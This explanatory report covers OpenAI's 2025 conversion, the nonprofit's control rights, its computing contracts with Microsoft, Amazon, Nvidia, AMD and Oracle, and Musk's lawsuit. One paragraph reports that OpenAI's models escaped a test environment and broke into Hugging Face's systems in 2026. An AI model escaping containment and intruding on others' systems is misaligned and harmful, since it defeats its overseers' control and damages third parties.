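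That comparison makes the old terms look better for the nonprofit than they were, because Microsoft's cap was growing by 20% a year. After ten increases, Microsoft's maximum return on its 2023 investment alone would have risen from $60 billion to about $370 billion, and the nonprofit would have been paid after Microsoft. The conversion therefore cost the nonprofit most if OpenAI makes enormous profits quickly, which is the case the cap was meant for. If the profits come slowly, the conversion might have cost it little or nothing. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told the Financial Times that the changes could shift "extraordinary wealth and power" from the public to investors.

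The Foundation kept some of that possible gain through the warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the additional equity as "significant" without giving an amount. Fortune reported that the Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society cope with AI's disruptions.

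### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to assess whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published the fullest version of the conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025.

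The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only that mission, not what Microsoft or SoftBank stands to earn. This is a much stricter duty than most public benefit corporations have.

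The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require changes to a model or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. A contract must also give it an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's board but cannot serve as a director on it.

The Foundation must also give written approval before the company does any of six things, including changing its mission, selling itself or its material assets, and creating new shares that can vote on directors. These approval rights are much like the investor protections that Microsoft used in 2025, but the nonprofit now holds them. The list does not include licensing technology, borrowing, or promising to buy computing. Unless the deal amounted to a sale of material assets, the company could therefore sign another exclusive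 licence or a huge compute commitment without the Foundation's approval, and replacing the directors afterwards would not cancel it.

The safety committee's authority has a similar gap. It covers OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. The published conditions do not give the committee a way to stop Microsoft from repeating its 2022 India test with a model it has already received, although the unpublished "safety guardrails" in Microsoft's licence might.

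Largely the same people also run both organisations. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

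Kolter's testimony at the same trial reflects better on the conditions. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes him, accepts that this is encouraging but says nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or why the committee acted. In a point-by-point review that September, the group found that OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do by late October, and that the contract underlying the committee's approval right was still unpublished.

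The group was most worried about an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the investigation. The incident shows a safety failure at the company, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs, so it is unclear whether the directors broke their duty to put the mission first.

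### Which approval rights investors kept

Fortune reported that the October agreement lifted a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital that dated from the 2019 deal. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI has since described its investors as ordinary shareholders who all own "the same type of traditional stock". This suggests that the old veto over major decisions disappeared along with the partnership structure, though no published document says so.

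There is reason to doubt OpenAI's description. SoftBank's 2025 terms promised it convertible *preferred* shares, which turn into common stock only when OpenAI goes public. The shares carried a right to get its money back before ordinary shareholders if OpenAI were sold or wound up. Preferred shares at private companies usually also come with vetoes, for example over new shares that would rank ahead of them. OpenAI's description may be loose, or the company may have changed the terms before closing.

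It is also unclear whether only the Foundation can remove directors. California's memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint them but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so other shareholders might also have that power. They could not choose the replacement, but the Foundation would find it difficult to ignore a majority that could keep removing directors.

A stock-market filing would normally settle such questions. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted one confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. By December 2026 it had not done so and had postponed the offering to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). For now,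 outsiders know more about investors' rights at Anthropic, which has published its filing, than at OpenAI.

In early 2026, OpenAI gave prospective investors a document warning that its business could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates its commercial partnership with us", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. OpenAI called this a standard disclosure. The passage concerns Microsoft as a supplier and distributor, and does not mention any power to approve OpenAI's decisions.

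The offering could also test the Foundation's rights. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts and prepare a challenge, but the notice requirement does not give the office a veto. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares.

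### Did investors push, or did OpenAI's leaders?

On one account, OpenAI needed investors' money, and investors forced it to abandon the structure that protected its mission. OpenAI partly endorsed this account in December 2024, when it said that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A person close to the company told the Financial Times that raising "$40 billion under a capped profit structure is not achievable". Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told the same newspaper that a mission-driven company that needs investors' money is in "a dangerous position".

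SoftBank's terms show that this is only partly right. SoftBank had agreed to pay $20 billion even if OpenAI kept the cap. Keeping it would still have cost OpenAI the other $20 billion, and OpenAI might also have had to refund the October 2024 money. But OpenAI accepted these conditions voluntarily, and it accepted SoftBank's three months after announcing that it wanted to convert.

The rival account is that OpenAI's leaders had wanted such a change for years and investors only set its terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted a private note from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, worried about professing commitment to the nonprofit. He wrote that if "three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is roughly a public benefit corporation. Altman's plan of February 2022, made well before SoftBank had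 invested anything, would have removed the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI's leaders also had something to gain personally. Fortune (2024) reported that the restructuring would give Altman equity and that investors had been concerned that he had none, though he told staff there were no plans for a "giant" stake.

Still, OpenAI's leaders wanted a for-profit structure largely because they needed capital. In 2017 they were already looking for a way to pay for much more computing. Even without demands from investors, they could tell what kind of company would be easiest to fund.

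The evidence is clearer for individual parts of the restructuring than for the whole. Investors were probably decisive in ending the cap, since SoftBank made $20 billion of funding conditional on it in writing. They seem to have mattered much less to the attempt to end nonprofit control. SoftBank's published condition concerned only how OpenAI paid its investors, and when OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge, Altman said that SoftBank was still prepared to invest the full $30 billion. OpenAI's leaders had therefore probably proposed to give up more of the nonprofit's power than their largest new investor required.

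Microsoft fits neither account well. It did not start the conversion, and it held the deal up for months mainly to secure its own position. The terms it won, chiefly access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and to models developed after AGI, match what the Financial Times's sources said in May that it wanted. This is good evidence that the approval right affected the outcome, although Microsoft might have won some of these terms anyway because it was OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Microsoft apparently used its power to get a better contract and left OpenAI's governance to others. The attorneys general, who could also hold up the deal, used that power to keep the nonprofit in control.

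## OpenAI's dependence on investors that supply its computing

Microsoft could use its approval right only when OpenAI wanted to change its structure, but its control of OpenAI's computing mattered every day, because OpenAI needs chips to train and test models and to serve customers. Since 2025, OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing very large contracts with other suppliers, two of which, Amazon and Nvidia, have also invested in OpenAI.

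### How a supply contract can work like a veto

An exclusive supply contract comes closest to a veto. A lab that has promised to buy from only one cloud company needs a waiver to buy elsewhere, and the cloud company can refuse, delay or ask for something in return. The cloud company can also limit the lab by building too little capacity. If Microsoft built fewer data centres than OpenAI wanted, OpenAI had to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

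A right of first refusal is weaker. Suppose Oracle offers OpenAI a data centre for $10 billion. OpenAI must first offer the contract to Microsoft, and Oracle gets it only if Microsoft declines. OpenAI gets its computing either way. But Oracle may not prepare a serious bid if Microsoft can then take the contract, so OpenAI may receive fewer and worse offers.

A lab that has committed to buy computing must pay even if it decides to train or sell less, so the commitment makes some decisions more expensive without blocking any.

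### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

Microsoft was OpenAI's sole cloud provider from 2019. It allowed an exception in June 2024, when OpenAI began renting Oracle's machines. The New York Times later put the deal at about $10 billion. The companies described the arrangement as an extension of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft remained an intermediary.

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The same day, Microsoft said that it had exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, and that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI had therefore still needed Microsoft's permission for Stargate. The CMA relied on the end of Microsoft's exclusivity when it closed its inquiry six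 weeks later.

While Microsoft's right of first refusal was in force, OpenAI signed with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and ordered another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt. No published evidence shows Microsoft using its right to take a contract from a rival. It may not have wanted these contracts, or may have waived its right in advance.

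In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to first claim on OpenAI's computing contracts, most of which it had let go anyway. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. The trade was more mixed for OpenAI, which could now choose its other suppliers freely but had to buy the promised Azure services even if another supplier made a better offer.

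Azure also remained the only cloud that could host OpenAI's API. In February 2026, when OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that this exclusivity covered only "stateless" use, in which a program sends a prompt, gets an answer and the connection ends. The main product that OpenAI agreed to build with Amazon was a "Stateful Runtime Environment", in which AI agents remember earlier work. This product falls outside Microsoft's exclusivity, so the Microsoft contract may well have influenced what OpenAI built, or at least how it described it. But customers also want agents with memory, so OpenAI might have built the same thing without the restriction. Microsoft would earn something either way, since its share of OpenAI's revenue included sales through other clouds.

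The April 2026 agreement ended this restriction. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and that new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft is unable or unwilling to supply what they need. Microsoft therefore still has some influence over the order of releases. The published summary gives no deadline for Microsoft to be ready, so it is unclear how long a slow launch on Azure could keep a product off Amazon's cloud.

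### Complaints about too little computing

In October 2024 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's employees were complaining that Microsoft did not give them enough computing. Some said Microsoft would be to blame if a competitor reached AGI first. That month Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing among its ideas. In February 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" (the chips that run most AI models) and would release its new model, GPT-4.5, to its highest-paying subscribers first and to others a week later.

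The GPT-4.5 case is good evidence that a computing shortage changed a release decision, though only by about a week. It is much weaker evidence that Microsoft limited OpenAI's computing, since Altman attributed the shortage to OpenAI's growth and did not say that Microsoft had withheld anything.

Microsoft had reasons to be careful about how much computing it supplied to OpenAI. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had not wanted Microsoft to become a host for one company that brought it a huge amount of business. He also said that month that Microsoft had more trouble finding powered buildings than finding chips. Even so, Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts.

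OpenAI's continued shortage of computing after it found other suppliers also supports Microsoft's account. In September 2026 OpenAI still felt "very short" of computing, according to an unnamed source cited by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. They also reported an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Microsoft's caution may have made OpenAI's shortage worse in 2024, but most of the shortage seems to have been industry-wide.

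### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon provided $50 billion of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). SoftBank and Nvidia provided $30 billion each.

Two days before the announcement, The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money might depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The terms were still under negotiation, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). The signed terms, set out in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), confirm the condition about going public. They required Amazon to pay $15 billion on 31 March 2026 and the other $35 billion once OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. Amazon could also pay any part of the money earlier.

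Amazon redacted the milestones when it published the contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether AGI was among them. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not one of the milestones. But The Information had described a payment that would start when AGI was reached, which Altman's answer does not rule out.

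Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion in July. OpenAI had not listed its shares by then, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones had released the money (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*). Perhaps none had. The contract apparently required Amazon to pay the whole remainder within five business days if OpenAI met the milestone, though the end of that sentence is redacted. Payment in two parts therefore suggests that Amazon made at least the first payment voluntarily. Alternatively, regulators may have cleared only part of the purchase, in which case the contract allowed a partial payment. Either way, the payments are not evidence that OpenAI reached AGI or came close to it.

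Until July, the contract gave Amazon some leverage over OpenAI. Amazon's $35 billion commitment would have ended if either company had validly terminated their separate agreement to offer OpenAI's models through Amazon. Amazon also did not have to pay while certain unnamed events were unresolved, or if OpenAI had signed an agreement to sell itself. The conditions about the companies' commercial agreements are entirely blacked out. All these conditions lapsed when Amazon paid in full, so it can no longer use that money to influence OpenAI.

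Amazon's lasting hold on OpenAI comes from supplying its computing. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Amazon announced that the two had expanded it by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI has promised to spend $2.76 with Amazon for every dollar Amazon invested. It must also use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI would have to adapt software written for Trainium before moving the work to Nvidia's chips, which makes Amazon harder to replace than a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware. OpenAI (2026) also made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, while it was still trying to get out of its exclusivity arrangement with Microsoft.

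No published term gives Amazon a board seat or a veto. Amazon owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. It bought Series C shares, which the contract distinguishes from "Series C-NV" shares. "NV" probably means non-voting, so Amazon's shares probably carry votes. Amazon cannot use those votes to choose directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint them. The contract also refers to an unpublished side letter between Amazon and OpenAI, called the "Investment Letter" and signed the same day. If Amazon holds any special right over OpenAI's decisions, it is most likely in that letter.

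### Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

The Nvidia deal shows why a letter of intent deserves less weight than a contract. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with an installment for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems OpenAI deployed, up to ten. Reuters reported that Nvidia would receive non-voting shares. Two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement. It never signed one for the full amount, and in early 2026 it replaced the letter with a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

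The change affects OpenAI's independence as well as its finances. Under the letter, OpenAI had to install more Nvidia hardware to receive each further payment, so slowing its expansion would have cut off further payments. The Information reported that the $30 billion would arrive in three installments, but no published term makes these depend on deployment. OpenAI did say that it would use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, three for running models and two for training them.

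AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, agreed in October 2025 to give OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares in return for using its chips. OpenAI is to deploy six gigawatts of the chips, and it received a warrant for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price rises. The final stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The agreement gives AMD no say over OpenAI, but OpenAI has a strong reason to keep installing the chips on schedule.

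Oracle is mainly a supplier to OpenAI. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle invested in Stargate, but no published document shows that it has a stake in OpenAI itself. Its contracts with OpenAI now total six gigawatts, and 鲍 and 张 reported that most of this capacity was still under development in September 2026. Stargate's $500 billion was always a plan, not a contract, and parts of it have changed. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their main site in Abilene, Texas.

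| | Investment | What releases it | What OpenAI has agreed to buy or deploy | Published governance right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion, fully paid | A listing, a secret milestone or Amazon's choice | $138 billion of AWS services, including 2 GW of Trainium | None, but a side letter is secret |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Three installments, according to press reports | 5 GW of Vera Rubin capacity | None |
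| AMD | None; OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Deployment and AMD's share price | 6 GW of AMD chips | None |
| Oracle | None in OpenAI itself | Not applicable | About $300 billion of computing | None |

### What the commitments cost each year

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for about $688 billion, and CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras for the rest. The total excludes the Nvidia and AMD hardware agreements. Adding them could count the same chips twice, because OpenAI rents many of its chips through cloud companies. The total may be too high because it takes contracts at face value, including some "up to" amounts.

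OpenAI and Microsoft have not published a timetable for the $250 billion Azure commitment. The yearly figures in the table are based on the assumption that it is spread over seven years, until about the time Microsoft's licence expires in 2032, and that the CoreWeave and Cerebras commitments are spread over five.

| Supplier | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 5 | $60 billion |
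| Microsoft | $250 billion | 7 (assumed) | $36 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 8 | $17 billion |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42 billion | 5 (assumed) | $8 billion |
| All | $730 billion | | $121 billion |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The average yearly commitment is about 2.4 times that. The multiple falls to 2.2 if OpenAI pays Microsoft over ten years and rises to 2.7 if it pays over five, so the missing timetable has little effect on it.

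OpenAI is not paying $121 billion a year yet, since much of the capacity does not exist. Its bills will grow as suppliers deliver that capacity, but OpenAI expects its revenue to grow faster. In a July 2026 presentation, it forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In the same presentation, OpenAI forecast spending of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. It could still cut the part of that spending it has not signed contracts for. In February, OpenAI had given investors a figure of $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things.

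### Would the payments make it costly to slow down for safety?

The cost to OpenAI of slowing down is the revenue it loses. Its fixed payments aren't part of that cost, because it owes them whether or not it slows down, but they matter because it cannot cut them to make up for the lost revenue.

This makes little difference for a short delay. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year and the safety committee held it back for three months, OpenAI would lose $2.5 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so the loss would be about 2% of that. This fits Kolter's testimony that his committee had delayed models without pushback.

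A long pause would be harder to afford. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year while the commitments rose to their average of $121 billion, OpenAI would be short by $71 billion a year, not counting salaries. The $130 billion, assuming it is all cash, would cover this shortfall for about 22 months. OpenAI would then have to ask investors for more money just after it had stopped growing.

OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how investors might react to a pause. Its revenue stopped growing for two months, although there had been no pause, and it was already struggling to raise money. It had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Forlini names slower growth as one possible reason. Investors might be more patient if OpenAI explained a pause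 in advance, but the episode gives little reason to expect that.

OpenAI could reduce the waste during a pause in training by using the idle chips to serve customers, test models or do safety research. It could also try to rent them out, which would be fairly easy while computing is scarce. A pause in *selling* a model that had turned out to be dangerous would hurt OpenAI much more, since it would remove revenue that the company already depends on.

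No public term excuses OpenAI from paying if it slows down for safety. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for the $688 billion OpenAI owes Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI can cancel part of its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, but no published term makes safety a ground for doing so. The unpublished contracts might contain such a term, although a supplier borrowing money to build a data centre would be reluctant to accept one. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but no public document gives it the power to suspend these payments.

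So the claim holds for a pause of a year or more, but hardly applies to the weeks or months of delay that safety testing usually requires. It is also a claim about incentives, and no published document or testimony shows OpenAI shortening a safety test because a payment was due. Competition would push OpenAI to move quickly even if it owed its suppliers nothing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two pressures apart.

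### Whether more suppliers means less power for each

OpenAI nonetheless appears much freer than it was when Microsoft supplied all its computing. If one of its five suppliers makes unreasonable demands, OpenAI can give its next order to another. Since 2024, Microsoft has given up its exclusivity in stages as OpenAI found alternatives, and by April 2026 Microsoft could no longer keep OpenAI's products off a competitor's cloud. OpenAI is also developing its own chip with Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in Broadcom's 2027 financial year.

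OpenAI's freedom to switch suppliers is limited. While demand exceeds supply, no other company has a spare gigawatt of computing capacity ready, so a late delivery can still delay OpenAI by months. Several of the suppliers also buy their chips from Nvidia, one of OpenAI's shareholders, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia if it moves work from Microsoft to Oracle or CoreWeave.

Having more suppliers helps OpenAI most when their interests conflict. Microsoft would have liked to keep OpenAI off Amazon's cloud and Amazon wanted it there, so OpenAI could use one as leverage against the other. Their interests mostly align on the pace of development. All of them earn more if OpenAI trains larger models and serves more customers, and none has an obvious commercial reason to support a long pause. Each supplier has less power than Microsoft had in 2023, but OpenAI's combined obligations to them are far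 larger than its obligations were then.

The size of those obligations also gives OpenAI some power. According to 鲍 and 张, Oracle had $638 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and OpenAI's $300 billion would be nearly half of it. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than it took in during its 2026 financial year and planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders to keep building. If OpenAI asked to take its capacity more slowly, Oracle could hold it to the contract, but would risk bankrupting the customer that its own expansion depends on. Oracle would probably renegotiate, but OpenAI would need its agreement, and Oracle could demand something in return.

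## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt so far to get a court to undo OpenAI's turn to outside investors. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken over a charity for their own benefit and that Microsoft had knowingly helped them. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether Microsoft's rights had harmed OpenAI's mission. An earlier ruling addressed who may sue to protect a lab's mission.

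### How a donation can create a trust

A donor who gives money to a charity for a specific purpose may create a charitable trust, which obliges the charity to use the money for that purpose. A gift for the charity's general purposes does not create one. Musk's $38 million came partly in quarterly payments of $5 million and partly as office rent, which he paid until September 2020. He testified that he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

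The written evidence for these conditions was thin. When Altman asked him for $30 million in 2015, Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that nobody had placed specific restrictions on the money and that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts.

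In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent that question to trial, reasoning that a gift can have a specific purpose even if that purpose matches the charity's own mission, as when a donor gives a research hospital money for medical research.

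Musk said that OpenAI's leaders had broken the trust gradually. After creating the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. Microsoft's investments and licences followed. Musk's lawyers also had private notes from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. Brockman was writing about converting OpenAI without Musk, so the remark is better evidence of bad faith towards one donor than of harm to the public.

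Microsoft had promised Musk nothing, but under California law, a company can also be liable if it knows someone is breaching a duty and gives them substantial help. The company must have more than a vague suspicion of the breach, though a jury may infer its knowledge from the circumstances.

### The claims that reached the jury

Musk and his AI company, xAI, first brought 26 claims against OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on, including racketeering and breach of an express contract, and set the antitrust claims aside for a later phase. Musk dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025. Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case* reported that he also dropped two fraud claims shortly before the trial.

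In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two of the three claims then pending against Microsoft. The claim that it had interfered with a contract failed because Musk had stopped alleging that a contract existed, and the unjust enrichment claim failed because Microsoft had received nothing directly from Musk. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* lists the three claims left in the case for trial.

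| Claim | Against | What Musk had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | His gifts created a trust, and they broke its terms |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | They unfairly kept a benefit that they had gained at his expense |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | It knew of the breach and gave substantial help |

The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final say on liability. She would also have decided the remedies in a separate phase.

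Musk wanted Judge Gonzalez Rogers to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, reverse the 2025 conversion and make the defendants hand over their gains to OpenAI's nonprofit. His expert put those gains at up to $134 billion, although Gonzalez Rogers questioned the method. Ruwitch (2026) gives a figure of $150 billion in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Press accounts of the remedies do not mention cancelling Microsoft's licence. Reversing the conversion might even have restored the partnership structure in which Microsoft held a veto over major decisions, unless the judge also removed the veto.

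### Whether Microsoft had gained too much

Musk's lawyers presented Microsoft's investments as a gradual takeover. They questioned Nadella about Microsoft's widening licence, its staff inside OpenAI and its say over major decisions, and argued that its approval rights amounted to control. They could also cite a 2022 email in which Nadella complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on OpenAI the following year. He wrote that it "makes no sense" to spend that much and "not have control of destiny", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

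The email is less damning than it sounds, because Nadella was asking for a new agreement that would give OpenAI's know-how to Microsoft, and the "destiny" he meant may have been Microsoft's own. It does show that he saw wider rights as a condition of investing more money, and Microsoft obtained them in January 2023.

Nadella answered that he owed a duty to Microsoft's shareholders, had negotiated the best deal he could and might have lost the whole investment. He also stressed what OpenAI had received, including custom-built supercomputers and the freedom to sell its own technology, Piedmont Exedra reported. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft deals executive, put the company's total spending on OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, counting data centres and hosting, and its direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. The two figures cover different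 periods and the second counts only direct revenue, so comparing them makes the deal look worse for Microsoft than it was. GeekWire cites an estimate by The Information of more than $30 billion in revenue from 2023 to 2025, including server rentals and sales of Microsoft's own AI products.

The risk Microsoft took is a good argument for a high return, but it has less bearing on Musk's legal claim that OpenAI's leaders had no right to sell what Microsoft was buying.

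### What Microsoft knew about Musk's conditions

The best-known exhibit against Microsoft was a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott testified that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director. Later that year, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit and joining the nonprofit's board. Hoffman would therefore have known of the plans, but this doesn't show that other donors did. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, Scott said he did not know.

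Wetter testified that Microsoft's checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". OpenAI had also assured Microsoft in each of the three agreements that it was not breaking an obligation to anyone else. Such an assurance is useful to an investor in court, but the party giving it has the most to gain from doing so.

According to Quartz, Nadella said Musk had never contacted him to object to the investments. But Musk had made his "essentially captured" complaint on Twitter in September 2020, and notes from a Microsoft meeting the next month record Nadella saying the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Microsoft therefore seems to have known that Musk was unhappy, even if he never told Nadella directly.

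Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, later used the same tweet against Musk. He told jurors it proved that, almost four years before he sued, Musk already believed the alleged promises had been broken. This argument conflicts somewhat with Nadella's testimony, because a clear objection in 2020 strengthens the case that Musk sued too late but makes it harder for Microsoft to claim that it never heard one.

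### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argued that the nonprofit had never lost control. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, testified that the board still governs both the foundation and the company, even though the foundation's stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's, according to Luciano-Adams. Defence lawyers repeatedly pointed out that the stake was worth about $200 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a bank robber defending himself by citing the money he left behind, Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported. The comparison assumes that there was a theft, which was the question for the jury, but Molo was right that a nonprofit's wealth is poor evidence of how much it controls.

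OpenAI's other main argument was that Musk had also wanted a for-profit, as long as he ran it. Under one plan from 2017, he would have held a majority stake and appointed four members of a 12-person board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk told jurors that his majority was supposed to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The plan damages his claim that he gave money on condition that OpenAI remain purely a nonprofit, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI later gave Microsoft too much.

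### What the directors understood

Musk's lawyers treated the $10 billion agreement of January 2023 as the point at which OpenAI's leaders "stole the charity". Shivon Zilis, who sat on the nonprofit's board from 2020 to 2023, voted for it. She had worked at three of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The news site Local News Matters (2026) reported that under cross-examination she also accepted that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid creating a for-profit subsidiary.

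Her vote made it harder for Musk to describe the deal as theft, because she was his close associate. The vote is weaker evidence that the board understood what it was giving Microsoft. Published accounts of her testimony do not describe what the directors had read before voting, or whether they discussed the licence, the embedded staff or the consent provisions.

Zilis did describe her reaction to another contract, a proposed purchase of energy from the nuclear fusion company Helion. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion. They disclosed it and did not vote, but she thought the deal came "out of left field". So at least one director looked critically at what management brought to the board.

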